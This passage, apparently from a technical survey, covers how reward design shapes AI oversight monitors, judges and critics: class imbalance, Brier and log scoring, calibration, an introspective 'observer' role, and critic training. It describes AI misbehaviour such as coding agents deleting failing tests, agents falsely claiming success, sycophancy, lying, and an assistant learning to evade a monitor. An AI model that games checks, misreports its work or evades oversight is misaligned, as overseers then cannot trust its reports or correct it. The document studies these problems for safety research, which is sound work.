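After deciding that the label should record attempts, a designer must choose a rule for scoring the monitor's answer against it. The simplest rule, which *DeepCritic* uses to train its critic, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This works well when shortcuts and honest runs are about equally common, but badly when shortcuts are rare.

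Suppose 500 of 10,000 coding runs (5%) contain a shortcut. A monitor that catches 90% of the shortcuts and wrongly flags 5% of the honest runs misses 50 shortcuts and raises 475 false alarms, so it is right 94.75% of the time. A monitor that always answers "no" misses all 500 shortcuts but is right 95% of the time, so it gets the higher reward.

If $b$ is the share of runs with a shortcut, $r$ the share of shortcuts caught and $f$ the share of honest runs flagged, a monitor beats the constant "no" only when

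$$b\,r > (1-b)\,f$$

A monitor that catches 90% of shortcuts scores higher than one that always answers "no" only if its false-alarm rate is below about 4.7% when 5% of runs contain a shortcut, or below 0.9% when 1% do. A good monitor can achieve this, but training usually starts with a worse one, which gets more reward by answering "no".

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, encountered this problem while training a model to judge competition programs. Faulty programs made up 85% of their training set. When they rewarded the judge only for a correct verdict, the reward rose during training, but accuracy on separate validation problems stayed between 56% and 58%. The judge could write and run its own tests, yet its average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to less than one. It was apparently learning to guess "faulty" without examining the program.

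Even a slight imbalance between good and bad training examples can make a judge less accurate. In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a judge of mathematical steps with a right-or-wrong reward. The judge scored 60.5 on ProcessBench when trained on equal numbers of good and bad steps. When 56.5% of the steps were good, it became biased towards approving everything and scored 47.9. The drop is surprisingly large, since approving everything would earn only 56.5% of the reward.

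The training algorithm may explain part of it. The judge answers each question four times, and the algorithm reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If all four verdicts are the same, there is nothing to reinforce. A judge that answers "bad" only 5% of the time will give four "good" verdicts on 81% of questions, so most questions do nothing to correct this habit. Xiong and colleagues saw training stall on identical verdicts and changed a setting of the algorithm to keep the answers more varied.

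### Correcting for rare cases

The usual remedy is to balance the training data. *Judging by the Rules* (2025), which trains models to check companies' statements on modern slavery, discards examples of the more common class until the two classes are the same size. It leaves the validation and test sets unbalanced so the results still reflect real conditions. On balanced data, the monitor from the first example would be right 92.5% of the time, and one that always answers "no" would be right only 50% of the time.

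Balancing also changes what the monitor's scores mean, because the monitor learns that half of all runs contain a shortcut. Suppose it gives a run a 90% chance of containing one, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 5% of real runs contain a shortcut, the designer has to multiply those odds by 1/19, which lowers the chance to 32%. Without this correction, the monitor will raise too many false alarms.

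*TWGuard* (2026), a study of a safety filter for Taiwan, found that the version trained at the natural rate of 7.2% unsafe examples raised fewer false alarms than the version trained on balanced data, but missed slightly more unsafe content. The natural-rate version's flags were also more often right at most levels of recall, so changing the balanced version's threshold would not have fully closed the gap. Balancing is a useful way to stop a right-or-wrong reward from collapsing, but I don't expect it to always produce the best monitor.

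Designers can also keep the natural mix and make some mistakes cost more. If a miss costs $C_m$ and a false alarm costs $C_f$, a monitor that thinks a shortcut has probability $p$ does best to flag the run when

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If misses and false alarms carry equal penalties, the threshold is 50%. If the penalty for a miss is ten times larger, the threshold falls to 9%. The first monitor's penalties on the 10,000 runs then total 975, compared with 5,000 for a monitor that always answers "no". Someone still has to decide how many false alarms one caught shortcut is worth, which depends mostly on how much time the reviewers have. *Judging by the Rules* warns that unequal penalties alone become brittle when one class outnumbers the other by more than 50 to 1, presumably because learning then depends on a few very large rewards.

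Deng and colleagues instead give most of the reward for evidence that a program is faulty. Their judge receives only 0.05 for correctly rejecting a program, another 0.05 for code that generates a test input, 0.10 if the input is legal, 0.75 if the input makes the program fail, and 0.05 for naming the right type of failure. After training on 20,000 programs, the judge found inputs that made 62.7% of faulty programs fail, up from 40.6%, and its verdict accuracy on their main benchmark rose from 71.4% to 87.4%.

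This reward is itself biased toward acceptance. No input can prove that a program is correct, so a correct acceptance earns the full 1 without evidence. A correct rejection earns only about 0.2 if the judge can't find an input that triggers the fault. If the judge assigns probability $p$ to a fault, the expected reward is $0.2p$ for rejecting without such an input and $1-p$ for accepting, so accepting has the higher expected reward until $p$ reaches about 83%.

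Subtracting 0.5 for accepting a faulty program would lower that figure to 59%. Deng and colleagues compared two matched training runs, one with this penalty and one without. On hard problems, the penalty raised the share of accepted programs that were correct from 77.8% to 81.0%, but lowered the share of correct programs that the judge accepted from 76.7% to 62.9%. They left the penalty out of their final model because rejecting correct programs is also harmful when the judge must choose between solutions.

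When each case contains many small questions, a designer can use a score that gives no credit for easy negatives. *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants one to three design faults in an interface and has a model check roughly 10 to 18 design principles. The reward is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the faults found, $FP$ the false alarms and $FN$ the faults missed. With 15 principles and two faults, answering "clean" throughout is 87% accurate but gets an F1 of 0. Finding both faults with one false alarm gets 0.8. The drawback is that every training interface contains a fault, so the model gets no practice at recognising one that has none.

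If the monitor gives each run a score, the easiest change is to lower the threshold after training. This catches more shortcuts but also causes more false alarms. The ranking of the runs stays the same, so the AUROC does too. Balancing the data and weighting errors unequally can have much the same effect during training, which makes it easy to mistake a stricter monitor for one that is better at telling shortcuts from legitimate runs.

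### Stricter without seeing more

*OSReward* tested 27 models as judges of 1,019 computer-use runs that people had labelled. As a group, the judges were too lenient, accepting failed runs about three times as often as they rejected successful ones. Many of the failed runs ended with the agent claiming success, and the judges relied more on the agent's text than on the screenshots.

On a harder subset, where about 70% of the runs had failed, Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge, at 69.7%. A judge that always answered "fail" would have been about as accurate, but its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures caught, would be 50%. Claude's balanced accuracy was 69.7%.

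The researchers then trained their own judge from Qwen3.5-9B, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. The table compares the original model with the final one.

| Runs | Model | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Original | 98.9% | 59.9% | 79.4% |
| All | Trained | 86.6% | 86.0% | 86.3% |
| Hard subset | Original | 97.7% | 14.1% | 55.9% |
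| Hard subset | Trained | 66.3% | 57.6% | 61.9% |

Plain accuracy on the hard subset rose by almost 21 points, from 39.4% to 60.2%, while balanced accuracy rose by only 6 points. Most of the apparent improvement came because a lenient judge became stricter and the subset contained many failures.

The researchers credit supervised fine-tuning with most of the real gain in accuracy. For reinforcement learning, they used about 3,100 runs, mainly failures that looked like successes. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict, 0.1 for a wrong verdict in the right format and 0 for a malformed answer. Validation accuracy rose from about 70% to 77% during this stage. However, the researchers found that the judge's overall ability to tell successes from failures had hardly changed, since it caught more failures but recognised fewer successes.

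The choice of runs probably explains this. When most training runs are failures, answering "fail" more often raises a judge's score, just as answering "no" does when shortcuts are rare. The imbalance was useful here because the original judge was so lenient, and a judge that accepts failed runs would reward an agent for failing. But a rise in accuracy on such a set is poor evidence that the judge has become better at telling failed runs from successful ones.

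Reinforcement learning can also improve a judge's ability to tell correct work from faulty work. On the hard problems in Deng and colleagues' benchmark, where two thirds of the programs were faulty, training raised their judge's accuracy from 65.3% to 84.5%. Always answering "faulty" would have scored about 67%. Their judge could run tests and earned most of its reward for finding real failures, whereas the computer-use judge could only reread a fixed record.

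### Why the Brier score rewards honest probabilities

A monitor that reports a probability lets its users choose the threshold later, provided that the probability is honest. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability $q$ and what happened, which is 1 if the run contained a shortcut and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, so the reward is the score with a minus sign. If the true chance is $p$, the expected score is

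$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The monitor can't change $p(1-p)$ without learning more about the run. The other part, $(q-p)^2$, is smallest when $q=p$, so the honest report has the lowest expected loss. If the true chance is 0.3, the expected loss is 0.21 for a report of 0.3, 0.25 for a report of 0.5, and 0.30 for a report of 0.

Squaring matters because the monitor would learn to round every probability to 0 or 1 if the loss were the plain distance between $q$ and the outcome. For an event with probability 0.3, reporting 0.3 would give an average loss of 0.42, while reporting 0 would give 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if honest reporting gives the best expected score.

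The Brier score also fixes the problem with the 10,000 runs. Always reporting 0 gives an average loss of 0.05, and always reporting 5% gives 0.0475. When the monitor that catches 90% of shortcuts flags a run, the true chance of a shortcut is 49%, and when it doesn't, the chance is 0.6%. If it reports those two probabilities, its average loss is 0.028.

The score is less useful for telling very small risks apart. Reporting 0.1% when the true chance is 1% adds only 0.00008 to the expected loss. The same error would add 0.014 under the logarithmic score, which is also proper and defines the loss as minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. But a single mislabelled run can produce an enormous logarithmic loss, so this score suits rare dangers only when the labels are very reliable.

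### Rewarding an answer and its confidence

An oversight model can answer a yes-or-no question with just a probability, but an open question, such as which file the agent changed, requires both an answer and a confidence in that answer. The Brier score alone is then easy to exploit, because a model can get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this by adding a reward for being right. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

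$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

For an answer with probability $p$ of being correct, the best confidence to report is still $q=p$. The expected reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises with $p$. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for one with a 30% chance. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and reporting its confidence honestly.

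The logarithmic score doesn't work in this formula, because its penalty has no upper limit. An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would score about −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would score 0. The honest answer would need about a 65% chance of being right to score higher.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require information from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and comparing each group's confidence with its share of correct answers. The last two columns give averages over six other datasets.

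| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other accuracy | Other calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. In a similar mathematics experiment, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy hardly changed (72.9% against 72.7%). Asking the model to analyse its uncertainty without changing the reward helped much less, leaving an error of 0.34 on HotpotQA.

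On unfamiliar datasets, the model's stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average. This is a serious problem for oversight models, which will often encounter behaviour unlike their training examples. The tested model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination either. A monitor that reports 5% for every run is perfectly calibrated if 5% of runs contain a shortcut, but its scores don't help anyone choose which runs to read. In the mathematics experiment, the combined reward and the separate confidence model had the same calibration error, 0.10, but the separate model was better at giving correct answers more confidence than wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

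The combined reward may also reduce accuracy more than these results suggest. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy dropped noticeably when they used it to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics. They argue that in an overconfident model, the changes that improve accuracy conflict with the changes that improve calibration. This is compatible with the proof by Damani and colleagues, which describes the best possible model but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

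Ma and colleagues therefore reward the answer and the stated confidence separately, and each reward affects only its own part of the text. They also compare the confidence with the share of correct answers across several attempts at the question, because the correctness of a single answer is a noisy target. On five mathematics benchmarks, their method matched the accuracy of ordinary right-or-wrong training and cut the original model's calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128.

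A monitor that only estimates the chance of tampering avoids this conflict because it has no separate answer to get right. The observer in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* also learns from a Brier reward.

### Rewarding many examples of a behaviour

A developer might want examples of prompts that make a model switch from English to another language in the middle of a reply. If the reward depends only on whether a prompt causes the switch, the oversight model can find one strange prompt that works and submit it every time. The developer would learn little about when ordinary users will see the behaviour.

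Transluce plans to have the oversight model submit a probability distribution $q$ over examples $v$, with the reward

$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim q}\big[\log p(v) - \log q(v)\big]$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability of the example under the program that defines the task. If $q$ gives any probability to examples that don't produce the required result, the reward is minus infinity. That would make learning almost impossible, so the program for finding behaviours counts a failed example as a success with a small probability, $e^{-\lambda}$. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the reward then becomes

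$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p_0(x) + \log p_S(y \mid x) - \log q(x,y) + \lambda J(x,y)\big]$$

- $\log p_0(x)$ measures how natural the prompt is, using a language model trained on ordinary text. Gibberish that happens to trigger the behaviour scores very low.
- $\log p_S(y \mid x)$ measures how likely the subject model is to give this response. It discourages the oversight model from making up incriminating replies.
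- $-\log q(x,y)$ rewards coverage. Spreading $q$ evenly over ten equally good examples adds $\log 10$, or 2.3, compared with submitting only one of them.
- $\lambda J(x,y)$ is the judge's verdict, from 0 to 1, multiplied by a weight.

Like the best policy in preference training, the best submission $q$ multiplies each example's ordinary probability, $p_0(x)\,p_S(y \mid x)$, by $e^{\lambda J}$ and rescales the results. If two prompts work equally well but one is twice as likely under $p_0$, the best $q$ proposes that one twice as often. As with the Brier score, the oversight model scores highest by reporting the true probabilities, though here they cover a whole collection of examples.

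Calculating this reward requires the subject model's probabilities for each response. Developers have these for their own models, and anyone can get them for open-weight models, but an overseer with only chat access usually can't.

### An imagined search for language switching

Transluce illustrates the reward with a search for spontaneous language switching, using $\lambda = 5$. The example and its numbers are invented, not produced by a model. In the first round, the oversight model proposes prompts that ask for a reply half in English and half in Spanish. The judge scores these low because a switch the user asked for isn't spontaneous. In the second round, a user asks about a grandmother's Spanish saying. The third round uses a wider range of prompts, including one about the Portuguese word "saudade".

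| Round | Naturalness | Likelihood under the subject | Judge's verdict | Verdict × 5 | Sum without coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −29.7 | −13.8 | 0.09 | 0.45 | −43.05 |
| 2 | −12.4 | −5.8 | 0.44 | 2.20 | −16.0 |
| 3 | −12.8 | −5.2 | 0.66 | 3.30 | −14.7 |

Transluce describes coverage only in words, as low, moderate and then healthy, so including it would probably widen the gaps between rounds without changing their order. Of the 27-point improvement from the first round to the second, 17.3 points come from more natural prompts, 8 from more likely responses, and less than 2 from the judge's verdict.

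The oversight model could try to raise the judge's score by padding responses with foreign words, but the subject model would be unlikely to write such responses, so the likelihood term would fall. The example also uses a cheap judge, Qwen3-32B, during the search and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, for the final submission, so there is less to gain from exploiting the cheap judge's quirks.

The weight on the verdict, $\lambda$, may need to be large when the behaviour is rare. With $\lambda = 5$, a success counts about 148 times as much as an equally probable failure. If the behaviour occurs in only one ordinary conversation in 1,000, the best possible $q$ would then show it in 13% of its examples, compared with 96% at $\lambda = 10$. Transluce suggests varying $\lambda$ from 0 to 100 in the training data for this task, which would include both values.

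The reward also gives only a weak incentive to cover the whole ideal distribution. A submission that matches half of the distribution and leaves out the other half loses only 0.69 points, and one that leaves out 90% loses 2.3. An oversight model could easily make up that loss with slightly more natural prompts. In the imagined third round, the judge's scores range from 0.83 for prompts that mix two languages to 0.31 for prompts on abstract topics. A breakdown like this would show a developer which kinds of prompt the search had covered, which the total reward doesn't show.

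## An observer trained on verified questions about its own model

Running a model shows how it replies to a prompt, or how it would have replied to a different one. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* uses questions whose answers can be checked this way to train an observer inside the open model Qwen3.6-27B.

Chat models read a conversation as a series of turns, each marked with a role such as "user" or "assistant". The researchers added one role for queries about the assistant and another for the observer's answers. The observer predicts what the assistant will do if the query comes after the user's message, and describes what it did if the query comes after the reply. The assistant never sees the queries or the answers, so they can't affect its later replies. The observer runs on the assistant's weights, so it can draw on much the same internal states that produced the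 reply, while an outside monitor has only the text.

Because the observer is a separate role, the researchers can also train it for accuracy alone. An assistant's training rewards other things too, such as pleasing the user, which can conflict with admitting that it never ran code it claimed to have run.

### Fine-tuning on predictions and hidden traits

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on about 45,000 examples, split evenly between two tasks. In one, behaviour prediction, the observer sees only a user's prompt. The researchers sampled five replies to each prompt and told Claude Haiku 4.5 to write questions whose answers fitted at least four of the five. For example, given a word problem about rowing speeds, the observer has to predict the reply's opening phrase.

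In the hidden-trait task, the observer has to describe how an assistant handled a user's request. It sees the prompt and the reply, but not the system prompt, where the developer's standing instructions told the assistant to show one of 500 traits. In one example, the assistant had to talk like a disappointed museum educator. When a user demanded a reply in lowercase letters, the assistant complied while lamenting the state of culture.

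These answers are less certain than "verified" suggests. Haiku wrote them, and no program checked that the predictions fitted four replies out of five. For hidden traits, Haiku handled five replies at once and sometimes mixed them up. In 15.2% of the examples, the answer quoted at least 25 characters that appeared in one of the other replies but not in anything the observer saw. The researchers left these examples in.

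### Measuring the effect of an edit

The second stage is reinforcement learning on questions whose answers come more directly from running the assistant. In one task, the observer predicts how an edit to the prompt would change the assistant's behaviour. The questions for this task come from CHIVE, a method developed by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) in *Would this change your answer?*

Their main example is a mistake by the model Gemma-3-27B. A script contained a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, that adds `min` to a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, `max`. So `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range as 2 to 9. The method investigates such a mistake in four steps:

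1. The target model answers the prompt many times (30 for evaluation data, 10 for training data). A stronger model reads the replies, picks out a surprising behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that identifies it. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 replies.
2. An investigator agent edits the prompt to test a possible cause, and the target model answers the new version the same number of times. Here, the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`.
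3. A separate model applies the same yes-or-no question to every reply. The mistake now appeared in only 1 of 30.
4. A judge reviews the experiments, and the researchers discard investigations that it scores poorly. Another model describes each edit without knowing its effect, so the wording can't give the answer away.

Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moves by at most 15. They drop edits that fall in between. The wide gap is sensible because two samples of ten replies can easily differ by chance. If the true rate is 50% both times, the standard error of the difference is about 22 points. Edits with no effect still make good questions because the investigator thought each one plausible enough to test. A training run of 28,330 investigations cost about \$26,000.

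The labels come from the measured rates, not from the investigator's explanation. The drop from 26 to 1 is a fact about Gemma even if the investigator misunderstands why renaming the parameters worked. A model still has to judge whether each reply shows the behaviour, so the yes-or-no question has to be clear.

Training on these labels improved models' predictions about new investigations, roughly to the level of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcript. When models were trained on the investigator's written explanations, their own explanations helped weak models predict the target's behaviour but misled strong ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

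For the observer, the researchers ran the method on Qwen3.6-27B and obtained 4,520 training questions. They asked for a rate instead of a yes or no. If the behaviour occurs in $k$ of ten replies to the edited prompt and the observer predicts a rate of $p$, its reward is

$$1-(p-y)^2, \qquad y=\frac{k+\tfrac{1}{2}}{11}$$

which is the Brier score turned into a reward. Suppose the behaviour occurs in two of the ten replies, so $y$ is 22.7%. A prediction of 30% earns 0.995, and a prediction of 90% earns 0.547. The adjustment to $k$ keeps the target away from 0 and 1, because ten replies can't show that a behaviour never happens.

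In the other reinforcement-learning task, the observer picks the description that fits the assistant's future reply. The wrong options describe replies that four other models gave to the same prompt. They are all plausible, so general knowledge of how chatbots talk isn't enough to pick the right one. To check the right option, the researchers sampled four new replies from the assistant and kept the question only if Haiku found that the option fitted at least three of them.

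### Keeping the assistant the same

All these labels describe the original assistant, which can change during the observer's training because the two share weights.

The researchers counter this with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own replies and a teacher model grades each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it (*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, 2026). Here the teacher is the original Qwen3.6-27B and the student is the assistant in training. The researchers interleaved these steps with the observer's training, so that distillation pulled the assistant's replies back towards the original model's whenever they drifted.

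The assistant mostly kept its abilities. Without reasoning, its score fell from 66.8% to 64.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and rose from 77.3% to 82.8% on GPQA Diamond, a science test. Its replies changed more. On a sample of prompts from the behaviour-prediction data, the median reply length fell from 178 words to 140, and only 70% of the original labels still applied. For hidden traits, 34% of the labels still applied, but each described a single reply, so some would probably not have fit a fresh reply from the original assistant either.

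Out-of-date labels may do little harm when training changes the model only slightly. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to answer questions about their own behaviour. Regularly recomputing the labels from the current model made no significant difference to the results.

Designers can also avoid the problem altogether. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) puts an "honest persona" into an adapter, a small set of added weights that is switched on only after the assistant has replied. The assistant's own weights don't change, so its replies can't change either. The persona was most accurate when it reread the whole conversation with the adapter on (96.0%, against at most 87.3% otherwise), even though this slightly alters the internal states behind the original reply.

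### Five tests of the observer

The researchers tested the observer on kinds of misbehaviour that it had not trained to detect.

| Test | What the observer has to judge | Where the answer comes from | Items | Observer's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Would the assistant's moral verdict change if the user had not stated an opinion? | Samples with and without the opinion | 1,500 | 0.863 |
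| Harm pressure | Did the assistant lie on a science question after the user mentioned a harmful purpose? | Samples with and without the harmful purpose | 146 | 0.814 |
| Reward hacking | Is the coding agent's next action a cheat? | GPT-5.5's review of runs with impossible tests | 40 | 0.985 |
| WeirdChat | Did the assistant lie, for example about being human or running code? | Claude Opus 5 and a Gemini model | 400 | 0.984 |
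| Value leakage | Would an irrelevant consequence shift the assistant's numerical estimate, and which way? | Samples with and without the consequence | 262 | 0.890 |

In one value-leakage question, the assistant estimates the total number of black spots on all the world's giraffes. The observer must predict what would happen if the user added that a high estimate would trigger a donation to a bad cause. With that addition, the assistant's estimates shifted downward.

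The researchers compared the observer with other methods on the same five tests.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| The same kind of training applied to the assistant, without a separate role | 0.877 |
| Honesty training | 0.864 |
| External transcript monitor (GLM-5.3) | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant directly | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, a larger outside model trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
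| Nemotron 3 Super, a larger outside model trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

Honesty training, which fine-tunes the assistant on general examples of honest answers, comes closer to the observer than the table suggests. With the method's own system prompt, which tells the model to disclose its thoughts truthfully, the mean rises to 0.884. It then matches or slightly beats the observer on sycophancy, harm pressure and WeirdChat. On reward hacking it scores 0.965, which differs from the observer's score by only 8 of the 400 possible pairs of a cheating action and a safe one.

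All of the observer's remaining lead comes from the value leakage test, where it scores 0.890 and honesty training scores 0.767. Without that test, honesty training would lead by 0.913 to 0.912. Value leakage is also the test most like the observer's training, since it requires predicting the assistant's behaviour. However, the comparison gave honesty training an advantage, because the researchers picked the best of nine honesty-trained versions and didn't tune a prompt for the observer.

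The activation oracle did better than the observer on 489 multiple-choice questions about replies the assistant had yet to write, answering 71% correctly compared with the observer's 63%. The oracle's training had included similar questions.

### Whether shared weights explain the lead

The researchers attribute part of the observer's success to privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that outsiders lack. Their evidence is the poor performance of Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, which learned from the same data without sharing the assistant's weights. (The paper's appendix gives 0.663 as Inkling-Small's best mean, not 0.684, but the gap is large either way.)

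I don't find this comparison convincing. GLM-5.3 also lacked access to the weights, and it scored 0.828 without training on the observer's data. The gap is largest on WeirdChat, where GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 from the text alone and Inkling-Small scored at most 0.627. Lack of access can't explain that gap, so the training or the scoring was probably a poor fit for the two outside models.

Other experiments have produced mixed results on privileged access. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict both their own behaviour and each other's, using 23,944 examples for each task. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model did. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, a trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, but another pair of models showed an advantage for self-prediction.

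Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found a clearer advantage on a different task. They trained models to describe what Llama-3.1-8B's internal states represent, then scored the descriptions by how well they predicted the model's activity. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 on its own states, the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 33.8, and Qwen3-8B scored 21.1. But the older Llama-3-8B scored 49.3, so a closely related model did about as well as the model itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a similar argument, that a model predicts itself best because it is better at predicting whatever resembles it.

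In the main tests, the observer was a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.6-27B, and the transcripts came from the original model. A developer could therefore leave the deployed assistant unchanged and run the fine-tuned version beside it as a monitor. This would cost more than adding a role to the assistant, but it would avoid the risk of changing how the assistant treats its users.

Deploying the fine-tuned version also has an advantage, because every other method the researchers tried worked better on it on average. Asking the assistant directly improved most, from 0.776 to 0.892, close to the observer's 0.899 on the same assistant. The researchers don't know why the methods improved. The assistant may have picked up the observer's skill at reporting, or its behaviour and internal states may have become easier to read.

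### What reinforcement learning added

The verifiable rewards contributed little to the observer's best score. Supervised fine-tuning alone brought the mean score to about 0.90 when the observer answered without reasoning. The researchers scored these answers by supplying the start of each answer and comparing the probabilities the observer gave to the possible next words, such as "yes" and "no".

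Reinforcement learning raised the observer's mean AUROC from 0.719 to 0.823 when it reasoned before stating a probability, and its average reasoning grew from about 600 tokens to 1,700. The higher AUROC only matched GLM-5.3's 0.822 with reasoning, and it remained well below the observer's own 0.907 without reasoning.

The researchers suspect that the answer format causes most of this gap. An observer might state "90%" for many different cases, which leaves them tied when AUROC is calculated, while its probabilities of "yes" and "no" would still differ slightly from case to case. This is plausible, and they could test it by measuring those probabilities after the reasoning. The reasoning itself may also sometimes lead the observer to abandon a good first judgement.

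So the stage with the more carefully checked answers produced the weaker monitor. This doesn't show that loose labels are better, because the two stages also differed in their tasks, amount of data and answer format. Zeng and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their experiments. Reinforcement learning on one kind of question about a model's behaviour often improved answers to other kinds, while supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not transfer reliably.

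### Rewarding a confession instead

OpenAI's confession training, from 2025, also rewards a model for reporting on itself. The model gives its main answer and then a separate confession that should admit any misbehaviour. A judge scores the confession for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a fault. According to Dietz and colleagues, models trained this way rarely failed to report misbehaviour, but the training changes the same weights that produce normal answers and could in theory make those answers worse.

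Overseers want models to confess misbehavior, but the reward for a confession depends on what the judge notices. If a coding agent deletes a failing test and the judge overlooks it, the agent can earn a high score by confessing nothing.

In reinforcement learning, the observer is rewarded for correctly predicting the agent's behaviour, so nobody has to spot misconduct in a finished run. For example, a designer could ask how often the agent would delete the test if the prompt said that tests were read-only, then run the agent ten times with that prompt and count. But the count doesn't settle whether the agent cheated in the original run. To judge that, the observer has to apply what it learned from predicting behaviour to a question its reward never covered. The main evidence that it can do so comes from the five tests.

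### Limits and spillover

Those tests cover one subject model, which answered with its reasoning mode turned off, and some of the test sets are small. The observer also chose from fixed answers, so the results don't show how accurate its written explanations are. Karvonen and colleagues found misleading explanations, which is a good reason not to assume that the observer's explanations would be as reliable as its choices.

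The researchers also didn't test the observer on a model with a planted hidden objective. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a related method. A model that has learned to hide something is a harder case than one that flatters a user, especially when the observer shares its weights. Training the observer changed the assistant, so later training that made the assistant deceptive might make the observer deceptive too.

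The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to reward or penalise the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer. Evasion is easier than it would be with a separate monitor because the observer and the assistant share weights. Penalising every reported test deletion could teach the assistant to stop deleting tests, but the same updates could instead make the observer stop reporting the deletions.

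## Rewarding critiques: preference, verdict or repair

A program can score an observer's fixed answers by comparing them with stored ones, but it can't easily do this with a critic's free text. Suppose a critic writes of the coding agent's run, "The agent deleted a failing test. Restore it, and return 0 for an empty list." A designer can ask people whether they prefer this critique to another (a preference reward), check whether the critic was right to call the run faulty (a verdict reward), or pass the critique back to the agent and test the revised program (a repair reward).

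### CriticGPT and human preferences

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used preferences to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that quotes passages of a program and comments on each. Most of its training data came from "tampering", in which contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, then described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. OpenAI asked the contractors to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three tries, though it didn't enforce this strictly.

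The same contractor then compared three model-written critiques with their own description of the bug. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it pointed out the inserted bug, missed other severe problems, invented a problem or contained a nitpick (a petty complaint). They also rated its overall quality. OpenAI used the overall ratings to train the critic with RLHF.

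Unlike most preference labelers, the person giving the overall rating knows at least one thing the critique should mention, which makes it harder for a convincing but mistaken critique to win. Contractors often disagreed about critiques of ordinary ChatGPT code and agreed more when they had a known bug to look for. Critics trained without tampered programs did much worse in automated evaluations, even on bugs that nobody had inserted.

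For natural bugs (mistakes that contractors had already found in ordinary ChatGPT answers), contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons, and to ChatGPT's equally often. OpenAI attributes the preference over ChatGPT partly to fewer nitpicks and invented problems. CriticGPT also caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. But it invented bugs and raised petty complaints much more often than people did. People who edited CriticGPT's drafts made fewer false claims than the model but more than people working alone, and their critiques were about as thorough as the model's.

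A longer list of complaints is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. McAleese and colleagues adjusted this balance after training. They generated 28 candidate critiques per program, added a bonus to each one's reward-model score for every passage it quoted, and picked the critique with the highest total, so a larger bonus gave longer critiques. They didn't know which setting would help human evaluators most. Without this search, the trained critic could be less thorough than ChatGPT on naturally occurring bugs, and it had learned to leave out kinds of error that contractors rarely inserted.

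### Rewarding a successful repair

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the human rater with a test suite. Their method, CTRL, has four steps:

1. A frozen generator, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, writes a program for a competition problem.
2. The critic reads the problem and the program but can't run anything. It writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict of correct or incorrect.
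3. The generator revises the program using the critique.
4. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all the tests, and 0 otherwise.

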